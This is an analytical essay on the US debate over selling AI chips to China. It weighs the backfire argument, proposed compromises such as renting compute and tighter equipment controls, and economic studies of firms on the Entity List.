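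Amodei thinks China is several years behind in mass-producing frontier chips, and that the critical period for building very powerful AI probably falls within those years. He also expects each generation of AI to help design the next. A one-year lead would stay the same if AI research proceeded at a steady pace, but it would grow if better models sped up the research. In that case, a five-year chip shortage could leave China behind for much longer than five years. A larger share of the chip market in the 2030s therefore seems a poor reason to sell China chips now.

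Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three ideas that became popular among American policymakers after ChatGPT's release: that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate for good. AGI here means AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. These expectations could be wrong, and the case for denying chips is much weaker if AI improves gradually and rivals can catch up.

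Amodei says in one footnote that he would oppose chip sales even if powerful AI were much further away, and in another that controls cannot delay China by more than a few years. Together, these claims weaken his argument that the controls cover the period that matters most. If powerful AI arrives in 2040, a Chinese chip shortage that ended in the early 2030s will have little effect on who builds it first, though he could still object to helping a rival in the meantime.

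### Why defenders doubt that sales would slow China

Huang expects sales to keep Chinese customers on American technology. American Compass replies that the Chinese government wants domestic chips for political and military reasons, so it will pay for them even when Nvidia's are better. China would then use American chips as a "bridge" until its own are ready. Anthropic points out that Beijing's main programmes to support the industry began years before the controls.

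American Compass accepts that sales might slightly slow China's development of its own chips, but argues that the delay would not justify them. If China would become self-sufficient in 2032 without American chips and in 2033 with them, selling from 2026 would give China seven years of American chips in return for a one-year delay. Sales would be easier to justify if they delayed China by five years, which is roughly what their supporters have to believe.

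The framework also argues that software is unlikely to keep Chinese customers, for much the same reason Patel gives. It adds that large American cloud companies are designing their own chips, and that if they can see the danger of relying on Nvidia, the Chinese government can too.

American Compass cites the history of trade with China as evidence. In 2000 the Clinton administration celebrated a trade deal that would let Americans help build China's information infrastructure. China then acquired foreign technology through joint ventures and forced transfers, developed its own versions, undercut foreign rivals with subsidies, and used its dominance for political ends. The framework gives solar panels, batteries, rare earths and 5G networks as examples.

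These examples suit chipmaking equipment better than finished chips. A Chinese company can learn to run a production line through a joint venture, while an H200 arrives complete from a factory in Taiwan. Chinese engineers can study its design, but they still need the machines to make a similar chip. Huawei is a more awkward example, because ITIF uses it to argue that cutting a company off makes it stronger. But Huawei had won nearly all of its share of the telecom equipment market before the United States cut off its suppliers. This timing supports American Compass's account of how Huawei became dominant, although the sanctions did not undo that dominance.

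Selling only older chips would not satisfy these critics. A survey question in American Compass (2026) summarised their view that this compromise is "the worst of both worlds", because China gets to expand its AI sooner and still has to develop its own chips as fast as it can.

### Chinese factories lack machines and memory, not customers

Defenders of the controls also doubt that lost American sales will make Huawei grow, because they think it already has more potential customers than it can supply. Its suppliers cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory, and Chinese foundries cannot buy the best lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. The foundries use older deep ultraviolet machines instead, and a larger share of the resulting chips is faulty.

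This claim depends on the equipment controls, which have large gaps, as American Compass acknowledges. China bought 70% of the deep ultraviolet machines that ASML sold in 2024. It hopes to make up for low yields by buying many machines, and it is trying to use them to make more advanced chips than they were built for. Five Chinese chip companies under American restrictions were top customers of the main American, Japanese and Dutch toolmakers from 2022 to 2024. The more those purchases raise Chinese output, the stronger the backfire argument becomes.

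Many of them therefore want stricter equipment controls as well as a chip ban. American Compass proposes that the United States stop sales of the better deep ultraviolet machines and their parts throughout China. It would prefer allies to agree, but if they did not, it would use the foreign direct product rule to block their companies' sales. The MATCH Act of April 2026 similarly aims to stop adversaries from buying critical American or allied equipment that they cannot build themselves, according to *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), from Senator Andy Kim's office. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that equipment controls were crucial to an American lead that "has to be sustained", The Korea Times reports.

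Smuggling is the other weakness. American Compass notes that the profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than double what BIS spends each year enforcing export controls. It recommends a bigger budget for BIS, technology that verifies where chips and chipmaking machines are, and a secure channel for whistleblowers.

### Civilian chips and military users

The H200 rule bars sales to the Chinese military. Defenders of export controls doubt that this ban achieves much, because AI chips have no separate civilian version. American Compass observes that a system for managing supply chains can also coordinate military logistics, and that software for inspecting factories can help guide weapons. China also has an official policy of military-civil fusion, under which the armed forces draw on the work of private companies and universities.

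China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) can benefit from chips in civilian data centres, because it can use the models that companies train there. Anthropic says that the PLA is already buying commercial Chinese AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. PLA strategists regard AI as a chance to overtake the United States, so defenders of the export controls expect the PLA to adopt whatever civilian developers produce.

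This evidence shows that the chips could help the Chinese military, but not how much. American Compass says that any export of advanced AI chips supports the military, yet a chip that ranks videos for a social-media company supports it very little. The framework also reports that the PLA made several requests for H20s in 2025, but its source is a social-media post. Denying chips may not keep AI from the PLA, because running a model takes far less compute than training it, and the PLA can download capable, publicly available models.

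Even a modest benefit to China's military could justify a ban on chip sales, because the companies making the deal do not pay the added cost of US defence. The usual argument for free trade assumes that the buyer and seller bear the costs of their deal, and American Compass argues that chip sales break this assumption. Economists call the effect of trade on a partner's military power a security externality. If Nvidia earns $20,000 from a chip and the sale adds $30,000 to later US defence spending, Nvidia and its customer both gain, but the United States loses $10,000 overall. The example shows why a government might overrule the seller, but it does not show that it should, because nobody knows the real defence cost.

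### Four aims for one policy

Defenders often say that the controls "work" or need to be tighter without saying what the controls are meant to achieve. A control can have at least four aims, and it can achieve one while failing at another.

| Aim | Sign of success | How a control might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Deny military use | Chinese forces lack compute or models that they want | They use a few smuggled chips or a model that anyone can download |
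| Slow frontier models | Chinese developers match American models later | They copy American models or rent chips abroad |
| Raise costs | China pays more for the same compute | The Chinese government covers the difference |
| Buy time | The United States gets important capabilities first and can prepare | It does nothing useful with the time |

A Chinese company that pays double for smuggled servers may still release its next model on schedule. And even if the best Chinese models fell two years behind, the army could still have all the compute it needs for its drones.

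Which chips to deny should depend on the aim. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025) would require Commerce to refuse every licence for a data-centre chip above certain thresholds, including a memory bandwidth of 4,100 gigabytes per second. The H20 has a bandwidth of about 4,000 and also falls just below the other limits, so the bill would have blocked the H200 but not the H20. Since the H20 is much better at running models than at training them, these thresholds make sense for slowing the development of frontier models. They are less suited to denying military use, which depends largely on running existing models. American Compass would ban both chips.

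Under the bill, Commerce could not change the thresholds for 30 months. To change them after that, it would first have to tell Congress how the new sales would affect leading Chinese AI companies, China's military and cyber capabilities, and the American advantage in computing. The U.S. Senate text requires no assessment of the effect on Chinese chipmakers, the main subject of Huang's argument. Digital Policy Alert's *Secure and Feasible Exports of Chips Act of 2025* (2025) lists the bill as still under deliberation.

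### What to do with a lead

A few years' delay is worth little by itself, because China would then have its own chips and American companies might have lost their Chinese customers for good. According to an opinion article in The Daily Wire, controls may slow China in the short term but are tools, not a full strategy. The article also accuses Anthropic of using the controls to promote regulation that would protect its own market position.

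The US lead in frontier models might also matter less than how widely AI is used. Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and public services rather than to build AGI, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* attributes China's focus on cheap, widely used models largely to the export controls. Anthropic accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster, but adds that wide use also takes compute. It does, but cheap models need less, so a chip shortage probably slows adoption less than it slows the training of frontier models.

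Amodei agrees that the delay has to serve a purpose, and describes it as a "buffer" that democracies can use to build powerful AI more carefully. If American developers are 18 months ahead, they can test a model for six months and still release it a year before China has an equivalent, but with a four-month lead the same tests would put them two months behind. He told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that his support for controls and his worry about an AI race "aren't really opposed". Anthropic likewise argues that when companies are closely matched, they feel pressure to skip safety precautions and governments hesitate to regulate them.

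A lead can also give people time to fix security flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic says this helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to exploit those flaws before anyone fixed them.

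Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it tightened the chip controls and stopped distillation. It also expects China to engage more productively on AI safety when the United States is well ahead. This second claim seems less certain, since a country far behind may see a safety agreement as a way to keep it behind.

A lead over China also does not stop American companies from racing each other. A company that spends six months on tests could lose its customers to an American rival. Amodei therefore wants both chip controls abroad and common legal rules for AI companies at home. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he put export controls among several measures that keep options open but "are not enough", and called for compulsory independent testing and for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. In the January essay, he had complained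 that American policymakers had largely rejected his proposals for both chip controls and regulation.

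## Positions in between, and what the dispute turns on

Few US policymakers want either the broad sales Nvidia seeks or the complete ban Amodei proposes. Officials, lawmakers and analysts have suggested several compromises that would allow some sales to China but block those they consider most dangerous. Each risks giving China more compute now without delaying its own industry, which American Compass calls the worst of both worlds.

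### Selling chips a generation or two behind

Before 2022 the United States generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead of China in important technologies, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026). The Biden administration then aimed for "as large of a lead as possible" and set fixed limits on chip performance. Rhodium Group calls this "freeze-in-place" and contrasts it with a "sliding scale", where the limit rises as Chinese chips improve. Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery supported the H200 decision as a return to the pre-2022 policy.

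In practice, the Trump administration has mostly judged chips by how far they trail the best American ones. Officials reportedly planned to sell chips about 18 months behind the best, and Lutnick defended H20 sales by calling it Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. But an old American chip can still outperform a new Chinese one. According to AI Frontiers, the H200 has 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C. Dwarkesh Patel estimated that the H200 was two to three times as good. A speaker at a briefing held by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called it six times better than the best chip available to China, though that comparison was probably with the H20.

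Congress may soon write a line of this kind into law. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Blackwell is the Nvidia generation after the H200. Maggie Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to attach the act to the annual defence bill.

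Representative John Moolenaar would instead base the limit on what China can make. In an August 2025 letter to Lutnick, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which he chairs, proposed selling only chips marginally better than the best China can make in commercial quantities. It would also cap China's total compute at 10% of America's, to prevent "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". AI Frontiers suggests selling chips that only match China's and keeping an American advantage of about eight or nine to one.

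AI Frontiers estimated that the United States had nine to twelve times as much compute as China in April 2026. That would put China at 8.3% to 11.1% of the American total, so Moolenaar's 10% cap would allow either a few sales or none. Nobody knows China's total precisely enough to tell which. The Commerce Department thought Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis put the number at about 800,000. Any chips sold because of a wrong estimate would also keep working for years.

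The current policy of allowing H200 sales to China already shows signs of failing both to slow China's AI development and to keep China reliant on American technology. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concludes that the sales help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term but do not appear to change China's drive to replace American technology.

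Export controls could also separate chips by use. Anton Leicht argues in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* that banning chips designed to run models broadens the purpose of the controls from stopping China's frontier development to holding back useful applications as well. Selling those chips while denying China the ones best suited to training would keep the narrower purpose. But Rhodium Group points out that compute for running models is arguably China's more pressing shortage, and that relieving it would help Beijing spread AI through manufacturing and logistics, where China is already strong.

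### Controlling machines more tightly than chips

Thompson has also proposed strengthening the controls on chipmaking equipment while dropping those on finished chips. According to *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, he reasons that refusing to sell chips creates the conditions for a Chinese competitor, but that SMIC is unlikely to advance much further until a Chinese company can build extreme ultraviolet machines. China could therefore still struggle to copy Nvidia's chips even if it could buy as many as it wanted.

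Chipmaking machines are also easier to police than chips. CSIS notes that toolmakers produce them in small numbers and that they are heavy and hard to transport, install and maintain, whereas chipmakers make millions of chips that smugglers can easily hide. In Noahpinion's *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, the economist Noah Smith says there is "very little debate" about the equipment controls and sees the dispute as entirely about chips.

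ICLE also argues for selling chips on the grounds that China would have less to lose from a war over Taiwan if its companies could no longer buy what TSMC makes. If Chinese companies depend on TSMC, a war that destroyed its factories would hurt China as well as the United States. The argument assumes that chip supplies would matter a lot in a decision to go to war, which is hard to know.

The weak point of Thompson's policy is that equipment controls may backfire too. Rhodium Group reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron have long said these controls speed up the development of Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC. If they are right, the policy would give China American chips while its factories are weak and lead to a domestic equipment industry later. The policy also needs cooperation from allies whose companies earn a lot in China. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from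 there. Congress has already softened the MATCH Act, the equipment bill now attached to the defence package. An earlier version would have barred firms like ASML from servicing some machines already in China, but the new one would let them apply for American permission.

### Renting compute to China

Renting chips to China through the cloud appeals to people who want Chinese customers to pay for and depend on American hardware without the United States losing control of it. CNAS's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025), a commentary that originally appeared at RAND, a research organisation, argues that a chip sold to China cannot be taken back, while a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time. American firms would also earn money twice, when Nvidia sells the chips to a cloud company and when that company rents them out. Just Security, a law and policy publication,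 also prefers renting, and expects software that runs on both Nvidia and Chinese chips to weaken whatever leverage chip sales give the United States.

US intelligence agencies might also benefit. Noah Tan (2026) notes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that US law lets the government collect intelligence on foreigners from American cloud providers, which could reveal what Chinese developers are doing. But he suspects this is why Chinese companies prefer data centres in other countries.

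Much of the renting so far has therefore lacked the safeguards that make the idea attractive. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips through a Japanese provider. Each of those chips is too powerful for Nvidia to sell to China. Together they have a TPP of about 540 million, 45 times the threshold that BIS set in November 2026. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, Cassia King (2026) estimates that renting even a modest share of American cloud compute could be adding more than 60% to China's own.

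The contracts can also be long. CNAS expects each renewal to give Washington a chance to negotiate, whereas customers replace purchased chips only every three or four years. But Tan says Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved much of the region's compute for five to seven years. Washington could still order a provider to cut them off, but Tan thinks it could do this only once, and the threat would give Beijing another reason to build its own chips. A company that lost access would also keep any model it had already trained.

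So renting can have the drawbacks of both, because it can give Chinese developers better chips than they could buy without making them permanently dependent. In his letter, Moolenaar tries to avoid this by proposing to allow renting only from American cloud companies, only up to the performance limit for sales, and only with records of each computing job. The companies would have to turn away military users and anyone trying to train a frontier model.

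The November 2026 rule restricts large rentals abroad but appears not to cover data centres inside the United States, so it may push Chinese customers toward renting from US data centres, as CNAS recommends. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House, would give BIS power over both kinds of rental.

### American buyers first

The GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence) would have given American buyers priority over Chinese buyers for AI chips. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, got it into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, which passed in October 2025. According to Mondaq, a chipmaker seeking an export licence would have had to certify that it had offered the chips to American buyers first, that it had no backlog of American orders, and that it did not expect the export to create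 one. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) adds that a chipmaker could not have offered foreign customers a better price.

American buyers would have had 15 days to claim the chips, according to MeriTalk. The Act applied to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. It exempted chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres, according to ExecutiveGov. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* reports that the first draft went further and called for officials to refuse all exports of the most powerful chips.

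Warren said American startups should not have to "wait in line behind China's tech giants". According to an opinion article in The Washington Post, Microsoft and Amazon also supported the bill, because Chinese cloud companies with advanced American chips might compete with them abroad.

Critics of the GAIN AI Act thought it would damage American chipmakers. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argues that foreign customers would hesitate to negotiate a purchase that an American company could take from them at the last minute. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objects that the Act covered even the older chips Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls.

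The Act's effect on China would have depended on whether American companies had enough chips. If a Chinese company ordered 10,000 H200s during a shortage, American buyers could claim all of them, and the Act would work like a ban. Once American companies had enough, nobody would claim any, and the Chinese company would get all 10,000. Uncertainty about delivery might even help Huawei, because a Chinese company could buy Huawei chips as insurance and then receive the American ones as well.

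Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to drop the GAIN AI Act from the final defence bill in late 2025. A year later, Huang told senators that American companies should get the best chips, and Banks asked him why Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against a bill with that aim. Huang said he did not know the bill's details. The January 2026 rule keeps some of the idea by requiring exporters to certify that H200 sales to China will not delay American orders.

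### How both camps can be right

These compromises are meant to balance an early gain against a later loss. An invented example shows why the two main camps can reach opposite conclusions about the same policy.

Suppose Chinese factories make one unit of AI compute in the first year. If the United States blocks chip exports to China, Chinese output grows by 60% a year. If it allows them, output grows by only 40%, because Huawei faces competition, but China also imports one unit every year.

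| Year | New supply under denial | New supply under sales | Total so far under denial | Total so far under sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 9.3 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 4.8 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| 6 | 10.5 | 6.4 | 26.3 | 22.3 |

Denial leaves China with less new compute for three years and more from the fourth. The total takes longer to catch up, because China has to make up for the imports it missed, and it moves ahead only in the sixth year. (If chips wear out after four years, the compute in use is already higher under denial in the fifth.)

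Someone who expects powerful AI in the third year would favour denial, because it would leave China with 30% less compute by then. Someone who expects it in the tenth would favour sales, because by then denial would give China more than three times as much new compute each year as sales would. ICLE also describes the real dispute as one about when powerful AI will arrive. Amodei expected it within two or three years, while Thompson doubts the controls help if it takes ten or more. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis thought the controls would let China win in the long run unless AI "does something in the short-term".

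But whether denial backfires depends on the growth rates. If Chinese output grows by 60% a year with or without American chips, sales give China one more unit every year, and denial never backfires. After six years China would have a total of 26.3 units under denial and 32.3 under sales. If output grows only slightly faster under denial, the backfire still happens, but later. With growth of 60% under denial and 55% under sales, China's new supply is larger under denial from the sixth year, and its total supply from the eighth.

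### Four questions of fact

The backfire argument holds only if Chinese chip output grows faster with the controls than it would have without them, for example at 60% rather than 40%. Output has grown since 2022, but that alone does not show that the controls sped it up, because demand for AI chips rose everywhere.

The comparison also depends on how many American chips China would buy if it could. If Beijing turned them away, the imported unit would disappear from the example, and Chinese output would probably grow as it does under denial. If China bought three units a year, new supply under denial would not overtake new supply under sales until the sixth year, and total supply would not do so until the eighth.

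**How fast can Chinese output grow?** If a shortage of chipmaking machines or memory capped Chinese factories at three units a year, withholding US chips would never leave China with more compute than selling them would, however many orders Huawei received.

**Did the shortage slow Chinese AI?** The table covers only compute. If Chinese developers can make up for a 30% shortfall in other ways, denying them chips gains the United States little in the first three years and still risks a stronger Chinese industry later. If the shortfall delays their best models by a year or two, the United States gets the time that Amodei wants.

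## Did the controls cause China's push for self-reliance?

China was trying to build its own chip industry long before October 2022, so the controls did not start the effort, but they may have made it bigger or faster. Suppose, as before, that Chinese output grows by 60% a year without American chips and would grow by 40% with them. Researchers can observe the first rate, at least roughly, but they have to estimate the second because the United States did impose the controls. They can estimate it from what China was doing earlier, from firms that the United States did not restrict, or from other countries that lost a foreign supplier.

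### Self-reliance before October 2022

*The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a late 2024 CSIS paper by Gregory Allen, traces China's self-reliance policy back to 2006. A national science plan that year called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology and started large state research projects. In 2014 the government created a chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, with about 139 billion yuan.

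Under the technical roadmap for Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from the following year, Chinese toolmakers were to supply half of the equipment for making chips at 90 to 32 nanometres by 2020. By 2025 they were to supply 30% of the equipment for 20 to 14 nanometres and build the more advanced type of deep ultraviolet lithography machine. They were to build an extreme ultraviolet machine by 2030. China set the 2030 goal four years before the United States persuaded the Dutch government in 2019 to stop ASML from sending such a machine to SMIC.

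The state also funded Chinese toolmakers directly. The Big Fund invested in AMEC in 2015, and Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the first broad chip controls.

Two American actions made the goal seem more urgent. In April 2018 the United States barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecom equipment. ZTE soon had to stop most of its business, until a settlement that summer rescued it. Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, said the episode had shown that China could not compete without its own chips and operating systems, however advanced its mobile payments were. Then, in May 2019, the United States put Huawei on the Entity List. The Big Fund raised another 204 billion yuan that October.

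YMTC, a leading Chinese maker of memory chips, began removing American technology from its supply chain in 2019. According to Allen, more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers were working on this full time before any significant American control applied to the company.

These events make it hard to judge the controls by comparing China before and after October 2022, because China was already reacting to US action against ZTE and Huawei in the earlier period. If its push for self-reliance went no faster after 2022 than in the three years before, the new rules may have had little effect, though American pressure as a whole could still have had a large one.

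### Money, orders and fear after October 2022

In May 2024 the Chinese government launched a third round of the Big Fund with 344 billion yuan, about as much as the first two rounds combined. The second round was 47% larger than the first, and the third was 69% larger than the second. The controls may explain part of that last increase, but the fund was already growing.

Officials also told Chinese companies what to buy. In CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell describe a reported 2024 order that gave telecom operators until 2027 to remove foreign chips from their networks. The government has reportedly told companies to buy Chinese chips and machines that are less advanced than foreign ones, and it has discouraged purchases of the H200.

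For decades the Chinese government had pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, and they had mostly resisted because foreign chips were better. Shivakumar and colleagues think the controls changed this by giving companies their own reason to buy Chinese chips. Using a slightly worse Chinese chip makes a company's product slightly worse, but the company may have no product at all if it relies on an American chip and the US government cuts off its supply.

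This is a plausible way for controls to speed up an existing policy, even without more government spending. But some of the evidence for it is weak. The paper cites a 9.8% fall in Chinese chip output in 2022 after the controls, but the rules only took effect that October. China was also locking down cities to contain Covid-19 that year, and global demand for electronics was falling. The paper also cites China's expansion in mature chips, which are older and simpler, where its capacity grew four times faster than world demand. That comparison starts in 2014, eight years before the controls.

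China also missed its main target of making 70% of the chips it uses by 2025, reaching about 30%. The controls may have contributed to this shortfall as well as to the push for self-reliance, since they kept Chinese factories from buying the best chipmaking machines.

### The disputed equipment figures

People who say that the controls backfired often cite the share of China's chipmaking equipment that now comes from Chinese companies. This share matters because if China could make its own machines, it could expand its chip output without foreign permission. But the published figures conflict. Foreign Policy in Focus' *The Chip War with China Is Failing*, a commentary critical of the controls, gives a share for 2024 that is little more than half the one Shivakumar and colleagues give.

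| Period | Chinese toolmakers' share of the Chinese market | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | 10–15% | Shivakumar and colleagues |
| 2023 | 9.6% | Allen |
| About 2023 | 15% | Bernstein, an equity research firm, cited by Allen |
| 2024 | 13.6% | Foreign Policy in Focus |
| 2024 | 25% | Shivakumar and colleagues |
| 2025 | 35% | Shivakumar and colleagues |

The figures for the share probably measure different things, so comparing them across years is unreliable. A rise from 13.6% in 2024 to 35% in 2025 would mean the share had more than doubled in a year, while a rise from 15% in 2023 to 25% in 2024 would mean fast but steadier growth. Allen calculates his figure from the dollar value of all equipment bought by customers operating in China, including foreign-owned factories. A figure that left those factories out, or counted machines instead of dollars, would probably be higher.

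Shivakumar and colleagues say that the 35% share exceeds the Made in China 2025 target of 30%. But in the roadmap that Allen quotes, the 30% target is for equipment that makes chips at 20 to 14 nanometres. The 35% covers the whole market, and Shivakumar and colleagues think the recent gains probably come from equipment for older chips. So China may have passed 30% overall without meeting that target.

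Chinese toolmakers' share of the Chinese market can also rise without any extra sales. Chinese factories bought many foreign machines in 2023 and 2024 because they expected tighter controls. In July 2024 the heads of two Dutch toolmakers, ASML and ASM, told investors that these customers would probably buy less soon, as they were struggling to absorb what they had. For example, if Chinese factories bought $40 billion of equipment in one year, including $4 billion from Chinese toolmakers, the Chinese share would be 10%. If the factories then stopped stockpiling and bought only $16 billion of foreign equipment, the same $4 billion of Chinese sales would make up 20% of the market.

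The Chinese share has probably grown since 2023, especially in etching and in depositing thin films, where local companies now supply about 40% of the market. It is much less clear how much of the growth came from the controls, and these percentages don't measure that.

### Wanting to replace imports and being able to

The two CSIS papers disagree less than their wording suggests. Shivakumar and colleagues write that the controls "clearly accelerated" China's drive for self-reliance, while Allen calls it "simply wrong" to say that controls always speed up the replacement of foreign technology. Allen accepts that American controls made the Chinese government and Chinese companies want domestic equipment more, but he denies that stronger demand is enough to show faster progress, which also takes skill, parts and outside help.

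Allen's main evidence is that China advanced fastest in industries without US export controls. China now dominates production of solar cells and the machines that make them, and it built a very competitive electric car industry with help from Tesla, which trained local suppliers and workers. Within the chip industry, Bernstein's analysts expected China to beat its 2015 targets for design and manufacturing but possibly miss those for equipment and materials. Allen thinks technical difficulty predicts these results better than export controls do.

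That comparison shows that an industry can grow quickly without controls, but not how quickly the chip industry would have grown without them, because chipmaking machines are far more complex than those for solar cells, as Allen himself says. Controls can also affect goods they do not cover. Shivakumar and colleagues report that Chinese companies switched to domestic mature chips partly because they feared future controls, and YMTC's campaign in 2019 is an example of the same fear. Fast progress in uncontrolled chips could therefore still be a result of American policy, though it would be harder to explain the growth in solar panels this way.

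Allen also collected the research spending of the eight largest publicly traded Chinese toolmakers. It grew very fast from 2015 and has grown more slowly since 2021. If the October 2022 controls had caused a boom, growth should have sped up. He suggests the earlier American actions increased demand for Chinese machines while still letting their makers buy American parts and advice, and the 2022 and 2023 rules took away much of that help. But he also says stockpiling could explain the slowdown, because Chinese factories that were filling up with foreign machines needed fewer domestic ones.

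The eight companies do not include Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which publish no such accounts. This is a serious gap because Huawei was under more American pressure than almost any other Chinese company and has filed a patent for extreme ultraviolet lithography. The controls may therefore have had their largest effect on these subsidiaries, for which Allen had no data.

American toolmakers told CSIS researchers in 2025 that their sales to China were still rising but would have risen much more if Chinese factories were not replacing their machines. The toolmakers want looser controls, so they have a reason to stress these losses. Still, their account suggests that the controls may have backfired even if American sales are rising.

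### How far to trust Huawei's leaders

Huawei's leaders have sometimes described American pressure as a favour, and even given thanks for it. In March 2023 Eric Xu, one of the company's rotating chairmen, predicted that China's chip industry would be reborn under the sanctions. Supporters of the backfire argument can present such remarks as an admission from a sanctioned company.

But Huawei has several reasons to say this whether or not it is true. Customers are more likely to buy from a company that seems to have survived the worst of the controls, and the Chinese government is more likely to fund one that promises self-reliance. The US may also relax the controls if it comes to believe they help Huawei. On the other hand, a company that benefited from Nvidia's absence would want the controls to stay, and would therefore have reason to complain about them.

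Huawei's leaders also say different things at different times. In June 2025 its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the *People's Daily* that the United States had exaggerated Huawei's achievements and that its chips were still a generation behind. This modesty could also have served Huawei, because the United States was then warning companies around the world not to use its Ascend chips. Actions that cost a company money are better evidence than its leaders' statements. YMTC, for example, assigned hundreds of engineers to replacing American technology, which it is very unlikely to have done just to impress Washington.

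### What happened to firms on American lists

Economists have tried to estimate the effect of controls by comparing Chinese firms that lost access to American goods with similar firms that did not. If a restricted firm's patents grow by 10% while a comparable firm's grow by 15%, the restriction appears to have reduced its patent growth by five percentage points. Most of these studies use the Entity List because it gives each firm's name and the date its restrictions began.

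*Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024, revised 2025), matched this list and two similar ones with a global database of suppliers and customers. After the United States listed a Chinese firm, the firm lost American suppliers and found new Chinese ones, but its total number of suppliers hardly changed. Its existing suppliers from other countries also earned more.

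This is good evidence that listed firms replace American suppliers with Chinese ones, as the backfire argument predicts. But the database shows who supplies whom without measuring the quality of the goods. A company that replaces a fast American chip with a slow Chinese one looks the same in the data as a company that finds an equally good Chinese one.

The American suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5% more than market movements would explain, a loss of $130 billion across 156 companies. The suppliers did not find replacement customers at home or in allied countries within three years. Their revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%, though they did not significantly cut capital investment. Studies differ on whether such losses reduce American innovation. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, the study of thirty firms mentioned earlier, found no substantial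 evidence of harm, but *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, by Liu, Ruan and Zheng, found that innovation declined among American suppliers of listed Chinese firms.

The results for innovation in China conflict too. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, studied companies on China's domestic stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022. Those on the Entity List increased their research spending and patent applications, particularly where competition was strong. At least four other recent papers find that listing increases innovation.

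Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2025), in *Technological Decoupling?*, found the opposite. They compared 182 Entity List firms in an international patent database with firms that had similar patent records. Listing reduced a firm's patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% when they adjusted for quality using citations from later patents. Most of the decline came from firms that had worked with American inventors and then lost those contacts. Firms without such partners filed more patents overall, and the strongest innovators suffered less than the rest.

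The researchers probably disagree partly because they count different things. A Chinese firm can file many minor patents at home to win subsidies or show its loyalty to national policy, and these count as innovation in a simple tally. Cao and colleagues left out the lesser category of patents that often protects small improvements, and their estimate became more negative when they took quality into account. That makes their result more relevant to whether China can replace difficult technology. But they studied firms that the United States listed between 2013 and 2019, so their result isn't direct evidence about the 2022 controls.

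The evidence on financial results is clearer. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, used accounts from 2012 to 2024 for private and publicly traded companies. Listing reduced a firm's revenue by 58%, its assets by 36% and its employment by 33%, but did not noticeably increase its risk of failure. All three work at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government. They acknowledge that they could not see whether listed firms moved business to new companies outside the list, in which case the accounts would overstate the revenue their owners lost.

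### Suppliers gain even when their customers lose

In a 2024 study, Han, Jiang and Mei found that American sanctions hurt the targeted Chinese firms and the firms that used their technology, but that Chinese firms whose technology the targets relied on became more productive and more original. Cao and colleagues likewise found a modest rise in patents in the fields that supply sanctioned fields with technology. These results fit the supplier data from Crosignani and colleagues, in which new Chinese suppliers got orders that had previously gone to American companies.

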